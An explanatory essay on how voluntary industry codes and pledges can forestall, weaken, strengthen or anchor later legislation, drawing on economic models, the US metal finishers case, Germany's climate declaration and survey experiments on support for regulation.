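# How Interim Voluntary Measures Shape the Laws That Follow Them

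## Interim voluntary measures and how their effect on later law is judged

An interim voluntary measure is a code, pledge, programme or permitted practice that firms follow without a legal duty, while a binding law is absent, proposed or not yet in force. Chemical makers, electricity suppliers, advertisers, car makers, internet platforms and developers of artificial intelligence have all adopted such measures, some on their own initiative and some because a government asked. A law often followed, and people disagree about how the earlier measure affected it. Critics suspect firms of volunteering small steps to avoid being compelled to take larger ones. Defenders see the measures as trials from which legislators can learn what works before making it compulsory. Both happen, and it is often difficult to tell which happened in a given case.

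### Four kinds of measure

Voluntary measures differ most in how involved the state is. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998), a survey for the OECD, sorts environmental schemes on this basis, and its categories apply to other fields with one addition.

An industry can write a code by itself, as chemical companies did with their safety and environmental programme, Responsible Care. Börkey and Lévêque found that codes of this kind typically set qualitative aims without providing for monitoring, reporting or sanctions. A code this vague gives researchers little to compare a later law with.

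Industry and government can also negotiate the content together. The government usually offers something in return, most often a promise not to legislate unless industry misses the target. In 1996 German industry federations promised to cut energy use per unit of output by 20% between 1990 and 2005, and the federal government announced that it would not introduce two ordinances, one on the use of waste heat and one on energy audits. By the mid-1990s a European Commission inventory listed more than 300 negotiated agreements in the EU, two thirds of them in Germany and the Netherlands. Most had no legal force. The Dutch agreements were the exception, because each firm that chose to join signed a contract that could make it liable in a civil court.

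A government can itself write a code that firms are not required to follow. The UK government's *Interim code of practice on online child sexual exploitation and abuse* (2020) was one such code, intended as a stopgap until a regulator could issue its own codes.

This section adds legal permission for an otherwise restricted practice to Börkey and Lévêque's list. EU privacy rules limit what messaging services may do with private messages, but a temporary exemption lets them choose to scan for child sexual abuse material (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). Unlike a pledge, a temporary permission expires if legislators do nothing.

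### Four effects on a law with several parts

Judging a voluntary measure's effect on later law means comparing the law that passed with the counterfactual, which is the law the legislature would have passed if the measure had never existed.

A voluntary measure forestalls a law when it prevents or delays it. Economists often call this "preempting" the law, but in law preemption means a higher level of government barring lower levels from making or enforcing their own rules. The measure weakens a law if the law passes in a laxer form than it would have without the measure, and strengthens it if the law passes in a stricter form. It anchors a law if the law ends up closer to the measure in level, scope or wording than it otherwise would have.

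Anchoring overlaps with weakening and strengthening. Take a provision with a number in it, such as a deadline. Write *V* for the number in the voluntary code, *L* for the number in the law and *L₀* for the number in the counterfactual. The code anchored the law if

|*L* − *V*| < |*L₀* − *V*|

that is, if the law ended up nearer to the code than it otherwise would have. If the code was laxer than the counterfactual, the anchored law will normally be weaker as well, and if the code was stricter, the law will normally be stronger. Where legislators borrow only the wording, they may anchor the law without making it any weaker or stronger.

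A statute is also more than one number. Its content has at least five parts, and a voluntary measure can affect some and leave others alone. The German energy pledge, which critics at the time compared with the measures it displaced, makes a convenient illustration:

- *Who is covered.* The pledge reached about 70% of industrial energy consumption. An energy tax or the waste-heat ordinance would have reached all of it.
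- *How strict the level is.* Industry promised 20% less energy per unit of output. The government had earlier announced a cut of 25–30% in total carbon dioxide emissions.
- *What kind of duty it imposes.* A law can oblige firms to publish something, to test something or to reach a result, and results come in different forms. A firm can meet a per-unit target while its total emissions rise, if its output grows fast enough. It cannot do that under a cap.
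- *Who verifies.* An independent economic research institute monitored the German targets.
- *What the penalties are.* There were none in law, because the German constitution does not allow the government to sign such agreements with industry.

Suppose Germany had later turned this pledge into a statute, keeping the institute and the per-unit targets but extending the duty to every firm and adding fines. If legislators would otherwise have chosen a cap and a government inspectorate, the pledge anchored the statute's kind of duty and its verification, and probably weakened the level it required. It may have had no effect on coverage or penalties. A voluntary measure can also forestall a single part of a law. For example, legislators might leave out an audit requirement because they believe an industry programme already takes care of audits. So whether a code weakened a law often has no single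 answer, and two people who disagree about it may be looking at different parts of the law.

### The counterfactual problem

Firms tend to adopt voluntary measures when they face a legislative threat, meaning a credible prospect of a law. An accident or a scandal frightens the public, legislators start drafting a law, the industry announces a voluntary code, and the law passes some time later. Because the same pressure produces both, the law would follow the code even if the code had no influence on it.

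Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* gives a theoretical reason for the same warning. It models a firm, a group of activists and a regulator as players in a game. When the regulator is present, the activists boycott the firm to make public regulation more likely, and the firm regulates itself to prevent it. An observer who saw only the self-regulation and the eventual rule would miss the boycott that led to both.

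The direction of the bias can vary. The economist Thomas Lyon argued in a magazine article for the Cato Institute (2003) that industries in the United States regulate themselves when the threat of law is strong, while government agencies set up voluntary programmes when there is no such threat because political resistance has already ruled out anything stronger. The Clinton administration's voluntary climate programmes, for instance, followed the defeat of its energy tax in 1993. A researcher who only counted cases would therefore find that laws often followed industry codes and seldom followed government programmes, and might conclude that codes lead to laws and programmes prevent them, even if neither had any effect.

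One real case involves American metal finishers, mostly small firms that plate and coat metal parts. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a rule on wastewater from makers of metal products. At the end of 1997 the agency and several trade associations launched a voluntary program for metal finishers, the Strategic Goals Program. Members pledged to cut water use by 50%, energy use by 25% and releases of organic toxic chemicals by 90% from 1992 levels by 2002. By the program's end, 550 facilities had joined. In 2003 the EPA issued its final rule and exempted the metal finishers. Judging by the dates alone, the program appears to have clearly forestalled new regulation of these firms.

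Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, studied the programme's effect on emissions using data on 199 facilities, 65 of them members. The facilities with the most to gain from the programme might also have been the most likely to join, so simply comparing members with non-members could mislead. The researchers therefore estimated each facility's probability of joining from its circumstances and used that estimate in place of actual membership. Over the whole period, joining brought little or no extra reduction in emissions, although members made larger cuts than non-members in the later years. The threat of the rule was associated with significant cuts by both groups, so most of the industry's progress seems to have come from the threat rather than the programme.

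That result concerns emissions. Most of the evidence suggests that the exemption had causes other than the programme. In 2001, three years into the programme, the EPA proposed stricter limits and argued that leaving metal finishers out would be inappropriate. Its stated reason for changing course in 2003, according to Brouhle and colleagues, was an analysis showing that half of the industry's job shops (shops that finish parts for other manufacturers) would close. Products Finishing's *Washington Roundup*, a trade press column, gave the industry's account, crediting lobbying and nearly $1 million spent on correcting errors in the proposal.

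The EPA's final rule, *Effluent Limitations Guidelines and New Source Performance Standards* (2003), also left out much more than metal finishing. The EPA had divided the field into eight subcategories and set limits for only one, facilities that discharge oily wastewater directly. The rule set no limits for shipbuilding dry docks or railway maintenance yards, which had nothing to do with the metal finishers' programme. This fits an explanation based on cost much better than one based on voluntary action.

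One piece of evidence does support the case for forestalling. According to NMFRC's *Regulations Report*, an update from the industry's technical resource centre, the EPA had agreed to take comments on a voluntary "template" of good practice as a possible alternative to regulating the job shops. This option may have made the exemption easier to grant, but the case for forestalling is still far weaker than the sequence of events alone suggests.

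### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers have four main ways of getting at the counterfactual. An invented example helps to show how far each one goes.

After two house fires, a minister promises a law on home batteries. Three months later, the battery makers' association adopts a code that requires members to report any fire to the safety agency within 72 hours. Two years later, the legislature passes a statute that imposes the same requirement on every maker, in identical words. A researcher compares the two texts and concludes from the match that the code anchored the law.

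Suppose that a month before the association adopted its code, the ministry had circulated a working draft with a 72-hour deadline, which the ministry's lawyers had copied from an older law on gas boilers. The association obtained the draft and based its code on it. The legislature would have passed the same sentence if the association had done nothing. In the notation above, *V*, *L* and *L₀* are all 72, and the amount of anchoring is zero.

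In an alternative version of the case, the ministry's draft set a deadline of 24 hours. The association replied that its members already had a system for reporting within 72, and the ministry adopted that deadline instead. *L₀* is now 24, while *V* and *L* are still 72, so the code both anchored the law and weakened it. The code and the statute are word for word the same in both versions, so comparing the two texts cannot show which one occurred.

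Comparing texts is still useful, because an odd phrase or a copied mistake is good evidence of borrowing, and anchoring is unlikely if the statute shares nothing with the code. It is harder to tell who borrowed from whom. The UK government's interim code has both of the complications in the battery story. Its drafters tried to fit it to the law they were planning, and several of its principles repeat the *Voluntary Principles to Counter Online Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse*, which Britain had launched with four other countries nine months earlier.

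The ministry's draft distinguishes the two battery histories. It is part of the record of negotiations, which includes dated drafts, consultation responses, testimony and public announcements. A good record can nearly settle a case. After industry made its pledge, the German government announced that it would refrain from issuing two named ordinances, which more or less made the bargain explicit. But the announcement does not show whether opponents would have defeated the ordinances even without the pledge.

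The people who write the record also have incentives that affect what they say. A trade association's lobbyists want credit from the members who pay them; the metal finishers' column put the savings to job shops at $750 million. Agencies tend to give reasons their statutes recognise. The Clean Water Act requires the EPA to consider cost and economic achievability, among other factors, but does not list the existence of a voluntary programme. The official explanation for the 2003 exemption would therefore probably have been about cost even if the programme had helped bring it about.

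Comparing jurisdictions can help show what would have happened without a voluntary measure. If a neighbouring country had the same fires and no industry code, and it also legislated for 72 hours, the code was probably unnecessary to the result. But it is hard to find a neighbour under the same threat of legislation. Börkey and Lévêque note that the chemical industry's programme was demanding in Canada, where companies feared new legislation, and mild in France, where they did not. Brouhle and colleagues cite similar work on American states, which found that firms cut toxic releases faster where conservation groups had more members and the threat of regulation was therefore higher. In both comparisons, there was more voluntary action where a law was already more likely. Legislatures also copy one another, so a country with no code may adopt a law that was shaped by its neighbour's code.

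Clean comparisons are scarce. *Voluntary agreements between government and business* (Bryden et al., 2013) reviewed 47 studies and concluded that governments may use experience from an agreement to help develop later legislation. It found little evidence on whether such agreements work better than compulsion.

Survey experiments avoid the problem of the shared cause because the researcher decides at random who hears about a voluntary measure. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran such experiments on American voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stringent regulation, most of all when every company in the industry took part. Because of random assignment, survey experiments offer the best evidence of cause of the four methods, but they measure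 opinion. In the battery story, an experiment could show that people who learn of the code become content with a slower deadline. Only the drafts and letters could show whether that contentment reached the ministry and led it to change the deadline from 24 hours to 72.

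## How a voluntary programme can forestall or reduce a law

Some people in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues lost interest in strict regulation after learning of a voluntary programme. They may have been naive, but the same response can be sensible. Getting a law passed takes time and money, and if an industry volunteers enough, the little that a law would add may no longer be worth the effort. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled this idea formally in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998), later published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* (2000).

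### The model stage by stage

In the model, identical firms pollute and identical consumers buy what they make. Consumers dislike pollution, but they also dislike high prices, and abatement (cutting pollution) raises the firms' costs. Events then run in this order:

1. The firms choose how much to abate voluntarily, which can be nothing.
2. Consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to enter politics. If they do, each pays a fixed cost to learn about the issue and organise. Both sides then lobby, and their spending determines how much further abatement the law requires. If consumers stay out, there is no law.
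3. The firms produce and sell, competing over quantity, with costs that depend on their total abatement.

The firms look ahead. For each amount they might volunteer, they work out how consumers would respond, and then they pick the most profitable amount. Consumers stay out of politics if

*U*(*v*) ≥ *U*(*v* + *M*(*v*)) − *k*(*v*) − *f*

where *U* is the value to a consumer of a given amount of abatement, *v* is the voluntary part, *M*(*v*) is the part a law would add, *k*(*v*) is the consumer's spending on lobbying and *f* is the cost of organising.

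Volunteering one more unit raises both sides of this inequality, but it raises the left side faster. Consumers who stay out get the whole unit, while those who enter get less than a whole extra unit because the law they win will be weaker. It will be weaker because consumers have less left to gain and so lobby less, while firms lobby harder because each further cut now costs them more. An extra unit is also worth less to people who already have a lot of abatement. Consumers who enter spend less on lobbying than before, but in the model this saving is too small to make up the difference.

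A company usually keeps a rival out of its market by making entry less attractive, because a rival that stays out earns the same whatever the company does. Here the firms make entering politics more attractive to consumers, but consumers still stay out because the firms make staying out even more attractive.

As an invented example, suppose that without voluntary action a law would require 10 units of abatement, that each unit is worth 1 to consumers, and that each voluntary unit reduces the legal requirement by half a unit. For simplicity, suppose also that organising and lobbying together have one fixed cost, and that consumers do neither if they would only break even.

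| Cost of political action | Units volunteered | Units a law would add | Does a law pass? | Total abatement | Consumers' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 10 | Yes | 10 | 1 |
| 9 | 4 | 8 | No | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | 10 | Yes | 10 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 8 | Yes | 12 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | No | 6 | 6 |

If political action costs consumers 9, firms can prevent the law by volunteering 4 units, because consumers would pay 9 to gain 8. If it costs 7, 4 units is not enough and the firms would have to volunteer 6.

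Firms that knew consumers' cost of fighting for a law was 9 would volunteer only 2 units rather than 4. A law would then add a benefit of 9, so consumers would only break even by fighting for it. Firms in the full model likewise offer just enough to leave consumers indifferent about fighting for a law.

When 4 units of voluntary abatement forestall the law, abatement is 4 instead of 10, but consumers are still better off because they keep the 9 they would have spent. Maxwell and colleagues prove more generally that, under a condition on lobbying discussed below, firms and consumers both do better whenever firms forestall a law than they would under a law with no voluntary action. This result counts the costs of politics, so it can hold even if the air is dirtier. In the model, the political contest already produces too little abatement, because consumers greatly outnumber firms and each consumer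 is tempted to leave the lobbying to others. Forestalling the law can move abatement even further from the best level for society.

A stronger threat of a law makes firms volunteer more, but only up to a point. If organising is very expensive for consumers, firms face no threat and volunteer nothing. As the cost of organising falls, firms volunteer more, until they may do better to stop and fight the law instead. In the illustration, when organising costs only 4, firms would have to volunteer 12 units to forestall a law, more than the law would require. They would do so only if it saved them enough on lobbying. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that public funding for consumer advocates can backfire by lowering the cost of organising so far that firms stop volunteering.

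Firms also have a free-rider problem, because a firm that abates nothing still benefits if other firms' efforts weaken or prevent the law. Firms that coordinate can therefore forestall a law in more circumstances than firms acting separately. Maxwell and colleagues argue that antitrust authorities should let industries coordinate on abatement.

### When a law passes anyway

The fourth row of the table is the most important for judging laws that follow voluntary programmes. There, the firms volunteered 4 units of abatement, consumers fought for a law anyway, and the law added 8. The law required less than the 10 units it would have required without the voluntary action, but total abatement was larger, at 12.

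Whether this law looks weak depends on how legislators write it. A requirement of 8 units on top of current practice looks laxer than the law that would have passed without the voluntary programme, while a requirement of 12 units in total looks stricter, even though firms do the same thing under both. A critic who says the programme shrank the law and a defender who says it raised the final standard can therefore both be right.

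Maxwell and colleagues prove this result only for cases where one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's works. If each side's lobbying made the other's much more or less effective, total abatement might not rise.

### The evidence from toxic chemicals

To test the model, Maxwell and colleagues used data on 17 toxic chemicals in American states from 1987 to 1992. A federal law required manufacturers to report their releases of hundreds of chemicals from 1987, and the EPA published the figures. A voluntary EPA programme announced in 1991 targeted the 17 chemicals, which the researchers treated as otherwise unregulated. Releases fell by 40% over the study period.

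They used the number of Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council members per thousand residents of each state as a proxy for the threat of legislation. Members of these conservation groups care about pollution and are already organised, so they should be able to press for a law more easily. But pollution might also affect membership. The researchers therefore replaced each state's actual membership with a prediction based on characteristics such as education and voting, much as Brouhle and colleagues did with the metal finishers. The average state had about two members per thousand residents. One additional member per thousand was associated with a drop in releases per dollar of industrial shipments equal to about 5% of the average.

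This method works only if education and voting affect emissions in no other way, which is doubtful. A state with more graduates may have newer factories, for example. With no data from before 1987, the researchers also could not measure how much publishing the figures had contributed. They found that emission rates converged across every state except Montana. They suggested that consumers there still found political action too difficult, noting that a copper company had long dominated the state. This explanation is weak support because they fitted it to a single state after seeing the result.

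A larger limitation is that the study measured emissions but not the laws that followed. Like the study of metal finishers, it supports the first half of the mechanism, that a threat leads firms to act. Testing the second half, that firms' action then prevents or weakens a law, would require checking whether the states with the largest voluntary cuts later passed fewer or weaker laws.

### If firms can back out

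Maxwell and colleagues assume in their model that firms cannot undo what they have volunteered. They give the examples of a firm building a cleaner process into its plant, selling an environmental group the right to decide how it logs a forest, or advertising its record so heavily that it could not retreat. They acknowledge in a note that abatement has no strategic effect if firms can undo it.

In the earlier case, politics costs 9 and firms volunteer 4 units. If the firms could drop those units once consumers had given up on a law, consumers who foresaw this would ignore the offer and fight for the law, for a net gain of 1, while those who did not would end up with nothing. Under the model, a pledge that firms can drop at will, such as an industry code without monitoring or sanctions, should therefore forestall a law only if people overestimate how long the pledge will last.

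Thomas Lyon, one of the model's three creators, argued in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), a magazine article for the Cato Institute, that if voluntary action disappoints, citizens can still press for a law, using the political resources they saved the first time. This is true if the opportunity is still there. Organising is easier after a disaster, when people are paying attention. If the cost of political action has risen from 9 to 11 by the time the firms backslide, a law worth 10 to citizens is no longer worth fighting for. The model has only one round of politics, so it cannot account for this lost opportunity.

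The model also assumes that consumers know how much firms have abated and what a law would achieve, which is a strong assumption for chemical releases. Because its firms are identical, it can't account for some real firms' volunteering in order to bring about a law that would burden their rivals.

### Firms that move first and regulators that wait

When firms differ, voluntary action can weaken a law in a way that leaves society worse off. In *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming*, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000) modelled two firms whose products differ in quality, which could mean environmental performance, and a regulator that sets a minimum standard. The firm with the better product has a reason to want that standard low. They explain in a working paper, *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, that a minimum standard narrows the difference between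 the two products. The firms then compete harder on price, so buyers gain and industry profits fall.

If the higher-quality firm can commit to a quality level before the regulator issues the standard, the regulator chooses a weaker standard and total welfare falls. A strict standard normally pushes both firms to improve, but a firm that has already sunk its investment will not respond, so the regulator gains less from strictness. Lutz and colleagues therefore warn against long delays between a legislature's order for new rules and their implementation. During such a delay, the public may praise a firm for exceeding the coming standard, even though the firm's early move is weakening that standard.

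Even the possibility of voluntary action can cause delay. In Egorov and Harstad's model, the chance that firms will regulate themselves saves administrative costs but postpones action. A regulator that might avoid the expense of a rule has a reason to wait. The delay could then begin before any firm acts, and a researcher who looked only for laws that stalled after an industry adopted a code would miss it.

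Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, asked how the outcome depends on what the regulator can do. In their model a firm first abates some amount on its own. The regulator knows the best quota for society but cannot enact it. It can only raise the probability *p* that the legislature will do so, by gathering evidence and making the case. It keeps going until a little more effort would cost as much as it was worth:

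*γ′*(*p*) = *U*(*q\**) − *U*(*r*)

Here *γ*(*p*) is the cost of achieving probability *p*, and *γ′*(*p*) is the cost of raising it slightly further. *U*(*q\**) is the value to society of the full quota, and *U*(*r*) is the value of what the firm already does. As the firm does more, a law would add less and the regulator makes less effort.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the quota is worth 10 to society and that securing it with probability *p* costs the regulator 10*p*² in effort. If the firm does nothing, the regulator chooses a probability of 0.5, and society's expected gain, net of that cost, is 2.5. If the firm volunteers abatement worth 4, the probability falls to 0.3, but the expected gain rises to 4.9 because society still has the voluntary abatement if the law fails.

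The result reverses if the regulator can first try to negotiate an agreement. The firm will accept only terms that cost it no more than the expected cost of leaving the matter to the legislature. Suppose the quota would cost the firm 12 and its own voluntary abatement costs 1. If the firm hasn't volunteered, the chance of a quota is 0.5, so refusing an agreement has an expected cost of 6. If it has, the chance falls to 0.3 and the expected cost is 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 1, or 4.3, so the toughest agreement it would sign is weaker. A firm that expects to negotiate volunteers only if doing so lowers the final target, so society loses whenever it volunteers. This happens only when the regulator is a strong negotiator, because the firm would get good terms from a weak one anyway.

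Fleckinger and Glachant also tried a version in which a law is certain to pass if the regulator pursues it, and effort changes only how strict the law is. In that version, self-regulation makes no difference to welfare. The order of events also matters. They point out that self-regulation raises welfare in an earlier model by Lyon and Maxwell, in which an agreement comes only after a bill has failed. These are all simple models, and small changes reverse the result, so none can support a general claim that voluntary action is good or bad for the public. Their results are more consistent on a narrower point, that an industry that has already acted gives others less reason to pursue a law.

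### Germany's climate declaration

The German industry pledge to cut energy use per unit of output began as a looser declaration in March 1995. According to *Germany*, the European Environment Agency's case study of the pledge, officials and industry associations first discussed an agreement in 1990, but the talks slowed in 1992. At the end of 1994, with an international climate conference in Berlin approaching, the government threatened to impose a carbon and energy tax as well as the ordinance on waste heat. Industry published its declaration just before the conference. Companies joined mainly to prevent the tax and the ordinance, and neither came into force at the time.

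In November 1995 the German industry federation BDI and its Japanese counterpart, Keidanren, opposed an energy tax in the *Joint Statement by Keidanren / BDI*. They considered the tax far too costly for its ecological benefits and favoured voluntary agreements.

In return, industry offered to cut carbon dioxide per unit of output by "up to 20%" between 1987 and 2005, with no monitoring or sanctions. Kohlhaas, Praetorius and Ziesing (1995), in *"Selbstverpflichtung" der Wirtschaft zur CO2-Reduktion*, warned that giving up broad, binding measures for so little would suggest that the government had abandoned its own climate target. Industry tightened the pledge in 1996, but Kübler (1998), in *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection*, calculated that by 1994 and 1995 firms had already achieved most of what this version promised for 2005. Some of the progress came from closing and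 refurbishing East German plants after reunification.

The sequence of threat, offer and shelved law fits the model by Maxwell and colleagues, but the offer itself does not. It was not binding, and most of it was not new. The government held industry to it by warning that it would still use regulation or taxes if the pledge turned out to be business as usual. Consumers also had no role in the bargain. Ministries and industry associations negotiated the 1995 text without environmental groups, which could only criticise it afterwards. Their criticism helped bring about independent monitoring in the 1996 version, and twelve associations adopted targets for total emissions or energy use. This process is much closer to the negotiation that Fleckinger and Glachant describe, where past abatement strengthens industry's bargaining position.

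The case that the voluntary programme forestalled legislation is stronger here than for the American metal finishers, because the European Environment Agency lists the absence of the tax and the ordinance among the benefits companies received. But the government also held back because it did not want to add to the burden on firms that already faced high energy costs and a special tax to pay for reunification.

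If the pledge did stop a tax, it did so only temporarily. European Sources Online lists an Ecological Tax Reform among Germany's later climate measures, alongside a new agreement with industry from November 2000. According to the International Energy Agency's *Agreement with Industry on CO2 Emissions Cuts*, industry promised deeper cuts in that agreement, and the government agreed in return to postpone regulation and take industry's contribution into account in the eco-tax.

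## Experiments on whether voluntary action lowers support for regulation

Models of forestalling assume that people want a law less once firms have started to act on their own. In survey experiments that test this assumption, the change in support for regulation has ranged from a fall of 20 points on a 100-point scale to a rise of about 3.

### Six issues and three audiences

The 20-point fall comes from Malhotra and colleagues, who asked about six environmental issues. They proposed strict laws to participants, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink and a ban on neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees. Some participants first learned of a voluntary programme in the industry. The researchers varied the programme's breadth (whether half or all of the firms took part) and its depth (how far it went beyond existing law).

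The participants in the experiment included members of the public, government officials and affiliates of the National Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group. Without a programme, the Audubon affiliates' support for regulation averaged 69. It fell by 20 points, to 49, when every firm had joined a deep programme, and by 14 points when every firm had joined a shallow one. When only half the firms had joined, it fell by 2 to 3 points. With every firm in a deep programme, the affiliates supported regulation about as much as members of the public who had heard of no programme.

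Public support for regulation started at 50 and fell by 10 to 11 points when all firms took part. Support among officials started at 39 and fell by 9 to 11 points. The depth of the voluntary programme made little difference to either group, so an industry that only wanted to calm the public would have had little reason to pay for a deep one. Even among activists, a shallow programme produced 14 points of the 20-point fall in support.

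Breadth of participation mattered much more. In a follow-up with officials, Malhotra and colleagues tested four levels of participation. The last column below shows each further drop in support divided by the increase in participation that produced it.

| Firms taking part | Fall in officials' support | Further fall per extra percentage point of participation |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 | |
| 75% | 5 | 0.2 |
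| 95% | 8 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 13 | 1 |

Sampling error makes the exact slope uncertain, but the last few firms seem to matter far more than the others. This is likely because a law is still needed to bind any firm that stays out. Free riders can therefore hurt an industry more than their share of the pollution would suggest. Here, hold-outs making up 5% of firms lost the industry 5 of a possible 13 points.

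Many real programmes fall well short of full participation. The German energy pledge, for example, covered about 70% of industrial energy consumption. If officials treated that like participation by 70% of firms, the follow-up results imply that their support for regulation would fall by less than 5 points.

### Laws that copy what companies already do

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, asked about a different kind of law, one that would require everyone to adopt a practice some companies had already adopted, such as sustainable forestry or selling only cage-free eggs. They considered whether a company's new policy would convince people that the problem was being handled or alert them to a problem that needed a law. In two studies, they found that corporate announcements could raise support for legislation, depending on the participant's politics.

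The difference between the proposed laws may explain the opposite results. A supermarket that stops selling eggs from caged hens already does what a law against cages would require, and its switch is evidence that other shops could do the same. A ban on all plastic food packaging would require far more of a retailer that has cut its packaging by a tenth. The cut shows only that a reduction of that size is possible, and someone who hears about it may decide that it is enough.

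This explanation is plausible, but comparing the two sets of experiments can't establish it, because they also differ in topic and in how many firms acted. To isolate the effect of the law, an experimenter would have to keep the voluntary action the same and change only what the law required.

### Coca-Cola, Walmart and a failed replication

In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill proposed that voluntary action changes several beliefs at once, and that these changes partly cancel out. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, a label for corporate efforts of this kind.) People may think a law is less necessary but more feasible. They may also trust the company more, or see the underlying problem as more serious. The researchers therefore expected small effects on support for regulation. They ran two experiments with more than 2,800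 participants in total, using samples designed to represent the US population.

The first experiment used Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste and a bill requiring refundable deposits on bottles. Some participants read about the pledges and others did not. Separately, some were told that Coca-Cola supported the bill, some that it opposed it, and some nothing about its position. Both statements were true, because the company had taken different sides in different places. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. They made Coca-Cola look more moral and more credible, but did not make its position on the bill more persuasive.

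Kim and colleagues designed their second experiment to make it easy for opinions to change. They chose neonicotinoids, an issue on which few people have fixed views and on which Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest fall in support. Some participants read about voluntary action by Walmart, which the environmental group Friends of the Earth had endorsed. All participants read arguments against regulation, so that nobody would feel awkward about opposing it. Support for regulation was about 3 points out of 100 higher among people who had read about Walmart than among those who had not, and it rose by about 5 points when the researchers compared the same people before and after.

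Participants who read about Walmart thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, and people who thought this were more supportive of a law. Participants who read about Walmart were also more likely to think that the problem was already being fixed, and people who thought that were less supportive. This fits the idea that the information had opposing effects on support. But the researchers randomised only the information about Walmart, not these beliefs, so other differences between people could explain the links between belief and support.

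Both results conflict with Malhotra and colleagues less than they seem to, because Coca-Cola and Walmart are single companies, and even a programme joined by half an industry had barely changed the views of the Audubon affiliates. The Walmart result is harder to reconcile with the idea that support falls when a law goes further than the voluntary action. Kim and colleagues asked about a ban on lawn and garden use, a complete ban and a labelling requirement, and overall support for the three rose.

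They also ran a replication alongside the second experiment, and its results conflict directly with those of Malhotra and colleagues. They told participants about action by a whole industry, as the original study had, but found no significant effect. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, which was only marginally significant.

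Differences in method might explain this. The replication compared each participant's answers before and after reading about the industry's action, and people may not want to contradict an answer they have just given. But in the Walmart experiment the before-and-after comparison produced the larger change, which makes this explanation less convincing. By the time of the replication, people may also have already assumed that big companies were doing something about the environment, so reading about it would have told them little. Chance probably also played a part. The largest of six estimates is usually somewhat too large, so a second attempt on the same issue should produce a smaller one. That could shrink a 10-point effect but is unlikely to remove it.

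The effect of even an industry-wide programme on the general public is therefore in doubt. The replication did not cover activists or officials, so the original results for those groups still stand.

### When people believe the firms

In *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020) surveyed 1,564 people about a national referendum proposal to regulate how Swiss firms behave abroad. About 60% supported state intervention at the outset. Learning of voluntary action by firms lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

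This is compatible with the success of shallow programmes among the American public, because people may fully believe a programme that promises little and doubt one that promises a lot.

If credibility matters, showing that a voluntary programme achieves little should restore demand for a law. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested this on 2,112 Swiss citizens of voting age. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read about voluntary action by either supermarkets or car importers, such as the supermarkets' promise to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes by the end of 2020. A third read the same claims followed by a mock magazine article accusing the firms of greenwashing, or making a business look greener than it is. The article on supermarkets argued that switching from plastic to paper did not benefit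 the environment.

Participants who read the accusation rated the firms' voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than those who read the neutral text, or about 11 points out of 100. Their views on legislation hardly changed. Support for requiring firms to report on their progress was 0.16 points higher than among people who had read only the firms' claims, a statistically weak difference of less than 3 points out of 100. Support for using legislation to drastically cut disposable products or petrol and diesel cars did not change significantly.

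Kolcava's findings cast some doubt on Thomas Lyon's reassurance that citizens can still press for a law if voluntary action disappoints them. Participants were disappointed, but their support for regulation rose little. Support for restricting disposable products was already high before anyone mentioned greenwashing, which may have left little room for it to rise.

### Opposite movements on the left and right

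An average effect close to zero can also hide opposite effects in different groups. Among Kolcava's participants, people on the political left and those most concerned about the environment became less supportive of government intervention after reading the firms' claims, and the article accusing the firms of greenwashing did not raise their support above its original level. Among people on the right, the firms' claims slightly increased support for regulation, though not significantly, and the greenwashing article increased it further.

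The American results have a similar pattern. Support for regulation fell most among the Audubon affiliates, who began with the strongest support. Kim and colleagues describe the increase that Dana and Nadler found as moderate and strongest among conservatives. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Private sector action may be linchpin to conservative support on climate change*, American conservatives and moderates prefer private action to public action, while liberals prefer government regulation.

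A conservative who distrusts environmental rules may take a company's decision to act as a sign that the problem is real and the cost bearable. An environmentalist already believes both, so they mainly learn from the announcement that there is less left for a law to do. This explanation would reconcile many of the findings, but it rests on comparisons between people with different politics, which researchers cannot assign at random. People on the left and right differ in many other ways that could affect how they read a corporate pledge.

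*Greening the Economy through Voluntary Private Sector Initiatives or Government Regulation?* (Kolcava and Bernauer, 2021) describes another distinction that may cut across party lines. In a survey of 1,677 Swiss adults, people who thought business and government generally cooperate on environmental problems were more favourable to self-regulation. Those who thought each gets in the other's way tended to want one or the other in charge. The survey did not include an experiment, so people's preferences may have come first and shaped their view of how business and government behave.

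### From an opinion to the text of a statute

Even a large and reliable fall in support in a survey experiment would not by itself show that voluntary programmes affect the law. Researchers tell everyone in the treatment group about the programme, but most people outside the experiment never hear of an industry code. If one voter in ten hears of it, and support among those voters drops by 10 points, average support drops by 1 point.

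Activists and officials follow their industries more closely than the public does, so the results for them are probably a better guide to politics, but those results have had the least follow-up. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments provide little evidence on whether voluntary efforts help firms lobby regulators or persuade campaigners to pressure companies instead of legislatures.

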